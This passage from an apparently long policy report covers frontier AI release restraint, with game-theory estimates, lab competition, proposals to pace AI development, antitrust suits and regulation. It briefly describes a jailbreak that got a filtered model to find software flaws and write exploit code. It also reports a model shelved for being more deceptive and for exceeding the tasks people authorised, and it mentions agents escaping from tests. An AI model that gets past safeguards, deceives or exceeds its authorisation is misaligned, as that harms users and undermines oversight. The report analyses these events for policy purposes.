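| Public release (both have Mythos Preview) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Early access (only defenders have Mythos Preview) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but it helps the attacker more, increasing the attacker's lead from a week and a half to three weeks. The attacker also finishes first under an embargo. The defender can get the repair out before the attack is ready only with early access to the model. The gap between the two sides' capabilities therefore matters more than their shared level of capability.

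The result is similar in the full game with two flaws, where attackers can also work backwards from a repair to find the flaw it fixes. When both sides switched from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but defenders' losses barely changed, falling from 13.8 units to 13.2. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.5.

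Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best early-access window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which saved defenders 3.48 units compared with a public release. They assumed that the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 units over the 24 weeks. With only one flaw to repair, the best window was 12 weeks. When they redrew the estimated capabilities at random 150 times, some early access was still best in 95% of the draws.

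The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. The delay cost isn't based on any company's accounts, and a higher cost would shorten the window. The game also assumes that the developer counts defenders' losses as heavily as its own, so *w*, the weight on outsiders in the earlier example, is 1. If *w* were below about a third, the developer would rather release the model immediately than wait the full 24 weeks, though it might still accept a shorter delay.

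In the game, every defender gets the model early and no attacker does, which a real programme can't ensure. Defenders can also see exactly how far attackers have got. On the other hand, the attackers care only about doing damage and not about their costs, so the game probably overstates how often they attack.

#### If a rival may release first

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work, but we can extend their example to include it. Suppose a rival starts selling an equally capable model with no effective safeguards in week 10 of a 24-week window. Attackers would then have the capability, so the last 14 weeks would protect nobody, and the developer would still lose 0.7 units over them. The developer should therefore end the window in week 10.

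The mere possibility of a rival's release is a much weaker reason to release early. The developer can see a rival's release on the day it happens and respond then, and each week it waits helps defenders. If anything, uncertainty about rivals is a reason to give defenders access sooner. A developer that releases early to be first does so for commercial reasons.

If a rival releases an equally good model with good safeguards, ordinary customers can buy from the rival, so the developer loses more business by waiting. This puts it under commercial pressure to release, even though waiting still protects defenders as well as before, because attackers can't do much with the rival's model. Something like this happened to Anthropic in April 2026.

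### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to the launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could do a lot of work before paying.

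Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers because of the model's skill at hacking. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) collects the evidence the company gave. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When given flaws in Firefox to exploit, the earlier Opus 4.6 wrote working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level before long, and some of them might not be careful. It hoped to sell models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

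| 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 | $125 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once vetted | $25 | $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone who paid | $10 | $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | $10 | $50 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | – | – |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations | $10 | $50 |
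| 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone who paid | $10 | $50 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 |

*Prices per million tokens.*

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said that many other developers would probably have models of this class within six to 12 months, and that Anthropic had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

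#### The safeguards and their tests

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The difference is Fable's filters, which are separate AI systems called classifiers. When a request seems to involve hacking or dangerous biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice, as with the attempts at copying described earlier. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, but they still affected fewer than 5% of sessions. This margin also protects against tricks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually get an answer only to a request that was harmless anyway.

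Before the launch, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. Another outside group used 30 publicly known tricks to make single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

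#### The government's order

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. The company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had used a jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already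 do. But it had got past a safeguard, and the government couldn't know that the next jailbreak would be as harmless.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that it is awkward for a company to warn that its model is dangerous and then fight a government that restricts the model.

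Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks in which customers could still buy rivals' models.

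### What OpenAI offered meanwhile

OpenAI sold its models to everyone but restricted risky uses. A week after the Mythos announcement, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It argued that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that its existing safeguards were good enough for it to sell its current models broadly.

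On 23 April, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. For example, an ordinary user who asks for code that exploits a published flaw gets a refusal or a safer alternative, while a verified defender gets working code to test on a private machine. A smaller group that passes stricter checks can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also run the attack against a live system the user has permission to test. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

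GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step attack described earlier in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten attempts. So within 16 days of Anthropic withholding its model, the public could buy a rival that had OpenAI's safeguards and perhaps half the success rate on a long attack.

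The two approaches soon looked alike. From June, Anthropic also sold one model in two forms, a filtered one for the public and a less restricted one for people it had vetted. It has since opened its own verification programme for security teams. The lasting difference was how many people each company was willing to vet in the spring. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had Mythos and described OpenAI's approach as more open.

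### Did restraint work, and why did it end?

#### What defenders gained

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in the browser, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. These results support the idea that early access helps defenders.

But Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing what the model found had become the slow part. Landolt and colleagues came to a similar view when they varied the capabilities in their game and found that the speed of writing and testing repairs mattered most. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In the game, a repair takes nine weeks to reach every user. At that rate, a repair that a partner shipped in May would still have been missing from many computers on the day of the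 release.

The programme was also small. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, saying that a capability "barely moves the needle" when only 200 organisations have it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need such tools. But it chose partners whose software has many users. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people, so one partner's fix can protect many people who never use the model.

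The window Landolt and colleagues suggested would have lasted until 22 September. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks before that, but its release didn't necessarily give attackers the new capability. If the classifiers worked, attackers who bought Fable got only Opus 4.8's help with hacking, and defenders kept an advantage. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but a criminal who had found one would not have reported it. There is no good way to count the attacks the classifiers prevented.

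#### Whether competition shortened the wait

Anthropic says it released the model when it did because its safeguards were ready. Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for its research, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The company had said in April that the timing of such a release would depend on safeguards, and it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

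That explanation is hard to reconcile with the statement of 2 June, since most of the work must have been finished by then. Anthropic also said that it wanted to move fast and had accepted overly broad safeguards to do so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had said no existing safeguards were sufficient. Boehm called the decision partly "competitive, plain and simple".

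Anthropic had also filed confidential papers for its stock market listing just over a week before the launch. But listings can push companies in different directions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the two companies moved in opposite directions in early September, while both were preparing to list. OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Anthropic, after complaints from customers, said its updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60% less often. The percentages don't show whether those cuts come from more accurate classifiers or looser ones.

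Competition probably shortened the wait, although the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to everyone, which put pressure on Anthropic's sales, but the model's safeguards kept attackers from getting the same capability. Without a rival, Anthropic could have limited Mythos Preview to its partners for the rest of the summer at little cost beyond delayed income. Even so, Anthropic waited for some safeguards instead of releasing Mythos Preview the day GPT-5.5 appeared.

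#### Scarce chips and publicity

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview purely for safety, but some people suspected that it couldn't have served everyone who wanted the model. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported in May that this suspicion had grown as Anthropic's service became unreliable and outside analysts questioned how large an advance the model was.

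A shortage of chips explains some of what Anthropic did, such as limiting Fable 5 on subscription plans, but it doesn't explain the April decision very well. A company with too few chips and a dangerous reputation to protect could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone at $25 and $125, or raised the price until demand fell to what it could serve. Anthropic instead turned away paying customers and gave its partners free credits. The shortage may have made that decision easier, since Anthropic couldn't have delivered some of the sales it gave up.

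Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified here. AISI, a government institute with nothing to sell, found that Mythos Preview could do things no earlier model had done, which supports his view.

Stratechery makes a subtler criticism, that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons but they nearly always suit its business. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to quietly weaken the model's answers to people building rival frontier models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After objections, it openly sent those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Such a rule slows both careless developers and competitors, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. Restraint that loses a company money is better evidence, and the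 clearest example here is Anthropic turning away customers for Mythos Preview.

#### What it cost, and what stayed restricted

The cost to Anthropic of withholding Mythos Preview seems to have been modest. Its models of this class were on general sale for only about three days of the second quarter of 2026, yet it made a profit that quarter. It might have earned more by selling the model, but it had other strong models to sell, and OpenAI's alternative was not clearly better. A firm with no other competitive product would have lost much more.

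Holding back also lost Anthropic less revenue once it could separate the dangerous uses from the rest. When it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave up every sale to a programmer or a bank. Fable 5's classifiers interfered with fewer than 5% of sessions, and users still got an answer in most of those. The premise that holding back loses revenue is therefore weaker when a firm can block particular uses of a model and sell the rest. This works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers and the classifiers keep blocking the dangerous uses.

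Since April, Anthropic has offered the less restricted versions only to vetted users. In November it priced Mythos 5.2 at 68% less than Mythos Preview, in line with that year's general price cuts. Buyers still have to pass a check, so the lower price shouldn't help many criminals.

However, the ordinary models are catching up with the restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Someone who broke through Opus 5.5's safeguards completely would thus have a better hacking tool than the one Anthropic had reserved for vetted users a few weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic now relies on classifiers to prevent the misuse that it tried to prevent in the spring by limiting access.

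### Other cases of holding back

#### GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In February it published only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that each stage was meant to give people time to study the risks before the next.

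Waiting cost OpenAI very little money, because it didn't yet sell access to its models. But it drew criticism from researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated or the delay was a publicity stunt. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original less than three months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

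GPT-2 supports the premise about rivals, since two people could reproduce the model within six months. It is weak evidence of what restraint achieves when a model is dangerous, because the feared harm had not appeared by the time OpenAI released the last version. The case also differs from Mythos because OpenAI was publishing the weights, which it could not recall.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

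The delay ended in November, when OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found it roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Customers therefore waited less than seven weeks longer than planned for a new top model from OpenAI. Meanwhile, the company kept selling GPT-6 Astra and launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. It may have lost some business when Fable 5.2 appeared on 9 November, but it did not fall behind for long.

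OpenAI held back a finished flagship model during a close race, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument about competition. But restraint was easier here than with Mythos, because a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions harms paying customers, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's example, who can take their business elsewhere. The July break-ins show that outsiders can be harmed too, so OpenAI may also have been protecting them, but it had a good commercial reason to wait either way.

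#### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the announcement, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

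The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The two companies now plan to adopt the newer standards themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Other organisations may well need longer, since replacing cryptography means changing every system that uses it. Secrecy is therefore useful only if it lasts for many months.

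That is doubtful, because two companies found the weaknesses independently. If three other developers each had a 10% chance every month of making the same discovery, the chance that all three would fail for six months would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Knowing that there is something to find could raise their chances. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

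Keeping the methods secret costs the companies little, because neither was selling them and no customer will leave to buy them from the other. Secrecy could become expensive if it also requires restricting the models. A customer with access to a model that found these weaknesses might be able to use it to find them again, so the companies must either keep such models off the market or block this use. They said they were adding safeguards to prevent people from using their models to develop new attacks. As of 5 December the methods were still secret, and neither company had said when it would publish them.

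## Agreements and laws that would let firms hold back together

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each of two firms earns 6 if both hold back and 3 if both release, but a firm that releases alone earns 8. Suppose they receive these payoffs every month and agree to hold back for a year, each intending to release if it catches the other cheating. Compared with keeping the agreement, a firm that cheats for *m* months before its rival notices gains 2*m*, then loses 3 in each of the remaining 12 − *m* months. Cheating is profitable only if it stays secret for more than about seven months.

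No firm can secretly sell a product to the public for seven months, so the threat of retaliation might hold together an agreement about releases, at least until the last few weeks, when a cheater has little left to lose. A firm could hide a training run for much longer, so an agreement about development would need inspectors and probably a fine. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the fine must exceed 4 to outweigh a gain of 2.

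The firms also need a limit that an outsider can check, such as a score on an agreed test. A rule like "no dangerous models" would leave each firm to judge its own. The agreement has to cover every firm that could replace its members. If a third developer stays out and releases an equally good model, both members end up like the firm that held back alone, with 1 each.

### What the firms could limit

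An agreement can limit what firms develop, what they release or what they charge. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a given capability level. Amodei uses the word more loosely. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they are, but he doesn't want to halt training.

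Only a limit on development would have applied to July's break-ins, and a minimum price would deter only crimes that people commit in bulk for money.

Prices are the easiest of these to check, because developers publish them. But an agreement on minimum prices is also the most obvious kind of cartel. The main proposals of 2026 deal with development and release, so firms would still be free to cut the prices of models they already sell.

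### What the companies proposed in 2026

In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the company's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

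The same month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

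*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement published on 28 July, makes a smaller request, that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The list of signatories has since grown to 1,386 and includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

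The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would be useful if the developers are in a stag hunt.

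Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, companies would let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

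The other company heads answered within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the details needed work but "the direction is correct". In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wondered whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, makes a more specific proposal. It calls for a law that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

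The better the new model is at research, the more a wait slows the company down. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, using the old one for 14 days sets the company back by just over two days, and a 90-day wait sets it back by 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. Häggström is right that 14 days is very little, but the rule delays companies most when AI is speeding up its own development most.

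The six-week training delay matters more to the argument about competition, because a leading firm gave up time without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish this much restraint.

### If China doesn't slow down

In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei partly agrees, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if US companies slow down by more than their lead.

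Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. China draws level after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a six-month lead and half speed, that takes 12 months, in which the Americans make 6 months of progress instead of 12. At 80% speed it takes 30 months, in which they make 24 months of progress instead of 30. Both cases delay the frontier by six months. Whatever speed they choose, the Americans can delay it by at most *L* months without falling behind.

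Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The lags measured for Chinese models in 2026 were all under a year, so a slowdown in the US alone probably can't provide the time he wants. It could provide more if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so likely requires an international deal. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious.

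Bessent assumes that China would refuse such a deal. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", which supports his assumption, though a government may say that about a rival's proposal and still negotiate. Bessent also assumes that developing more capable AI first is worth it even if American developers can't control what they build. Someone who expects a disaster whoever wins has much less reason to care whether the US is ahead.

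### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Many critics think the companies want rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and a large compliance staff. David Sacks, a former Trump official, says a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that American models would be stuck waiting for approval while Chinese models would not. Fortune (2026) replied in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

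Whether a testing law would burden start-ups depends on where it sets its threshold. A $10 million test adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but doubles the cost of a $10 million model. Amodei's proposal covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which a ten-person company is unlikely to reach. A well-funded challenger might reach it, and the cost would burden it more than it burdens Anthropic.

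The companies' lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the charge. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. He was accusing the company of hypocrisy, but the lobbying also suggests that OpenAI didn't expect the audits to hurt its rivals more than itself.

The type of limit also affects the leader's profits. In the earlier pricing example with the $50 and $40 models, if the law makes every firm improve at the same slow rate, the $10 gap lasts, and so does the leader's $10 margin. If the law instead sets a ceiling at the leader's level, the rival can catch up and the price falls to cost. A leader that only wanted to protect its profits would therefore have little reason to lobby for a ceiling.

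Karpf agrees that commercial incentives push companies to be reckless, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His objection applies much more to a private agreement than to a law.

### Why an agreement could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause could fall into this group, since the firms would promise each other not to develop or sell products.

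A court might reject safety as a defence even if it does weigh an agreement's benefits. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. In the earlier pricing example, users gain $10 a task when a second firm releases a $50 model. If an agreement kept that model off the market, a court would readily count the users' loss of $10 a task, but it might refuse to count the people the model would have harmed.

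Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and a lot if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

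Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

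The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), but the companies say competition rules this out. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

No exemption existed when the plaintiffs filed their complaint. Senators Banks and Schiff had introduced a bill in July, but it would cover only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.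 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Competition lawyers mostly want something milder than a special antitrust exemption from Congress. Virtually none of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted one, and several preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

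Guidance would help with research and testing, but it probably wouldn't be enough for a pause. It wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and a company that loses pays three times the damages. The cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019, such as joint safety research and greater openness, is much safer legally because nobody promises to withhold a product. Felstead thinks the cleanest way to get a real pause is a law that requires one, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

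### How different laws change the decision

In this report's first example, a release earned the developer 100, gave users 150 and cost outsiders 400. Here is how four laws would change that decision.

| | Firm's gain from releasing | Does it release? | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | Yes | −150 |
| Liability for 40% of the harm | −60 | No | 0 |
| Licence refused | – | No | 0 |
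| Tax of 50 on the release | 50 | Yes | −150 |
| Required safeguards that cost 30 and prevent 80% of the harm | 70 | Yes | +140 |

*Society's total includes the tax revenue.*

**Liability** does better than the table shows if those safeguards exist. The firm could add them for 30, pay 40% of the remaining harm of 80, and still earn 38, so it would release the model with the safeguards. No regulator has to know beforehand which safeguards are right. But liability is a weak deterrent, as noted earlier, when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay.

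A **release licence** doesn't depend on what the firm can pay. It also binds rivals, so a firm waiting for approval loses fewer customers. But officials must judge each model before it goes on sale, and they can make mistakes or play favourites. Amodei therefore wants to limit their power to his four risks. The US came close to licensing in 2026 without passing a law. The government cut off Anthropic's models in June, and it also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes the process as having few rules and little transparency.

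A **tax** on releases would have to exceed 100 to stop this one. A tax on each task would hardly discourage release, because it raises every seller's costs equally and leaves a better model with the same margin over its rival. It would raise prices, though. A tax of just over $1 a task would make the invoice fraud unprofitable at $4 an attempt, but it would also deter some honest users. Taxing training computation is riskier, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limits on resources can backfire.

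**Minimum safeguards** are most useful when customers dislike them. If every firm has to add the same filters, customers can't avoid them by switching firms, so a firm that wanted them anyway loses very little by adding them.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

The EU had the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue, so a large developer would probably fear losing the European market more than the fine. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests. Some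 lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

Britain was seeking an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law of its own. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that humans must always keep control of AI. He planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to propose a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

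California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers disclose more about safety. These laws help rivals and the public see what a company is doing, but they don't stop a dangerous release. The sponsors of the three strongest state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). At the federal level, Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports putting outside evaluators inside companies. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which makes a strong AI law more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, and he rejected calls for regulation in September.

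The US and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents in September. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither step limits what a developer in either country may build or release.

### Open-weight models from outside the agreement

Suppose every closed developer agrees to hold back models that are very good at hacking, and six months later a developer outside the agreement publishes the weights of such a model. Criminals can then use it, so the agreement no longer prevents much misuse. The members also lose money during those six months. If their current models are worth $50 a task and the best open model improves steadily from $40 to $50 over that time, their margin falls from $10 to nothing, and they earn half of what they would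 have earned if it had stayed at $10.

An agreement on releases may therefore last only about six months, the time open-weight models take to catch up. That could still be worthwhile for defending against hacking, since it is slightly longer than the 24 weeks of early access that Landolt and colleagues thought best for defenders. But it is far too short for the years of safety research that Lifland wants.

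If a firm outside the agreement releases an open-weight model, governments can protect the members' sales more easily than they can protect people from criminals who use the model. They can forbid companies to host or sell it, which keeps most business customers away, but criminals can still download the weights. Making the model harder to build would help more. According to Willison, Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but has said that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei's proposal to let the government reverse a release can't work once the weights are public, so any test of an open-weight model would have to come before publication.

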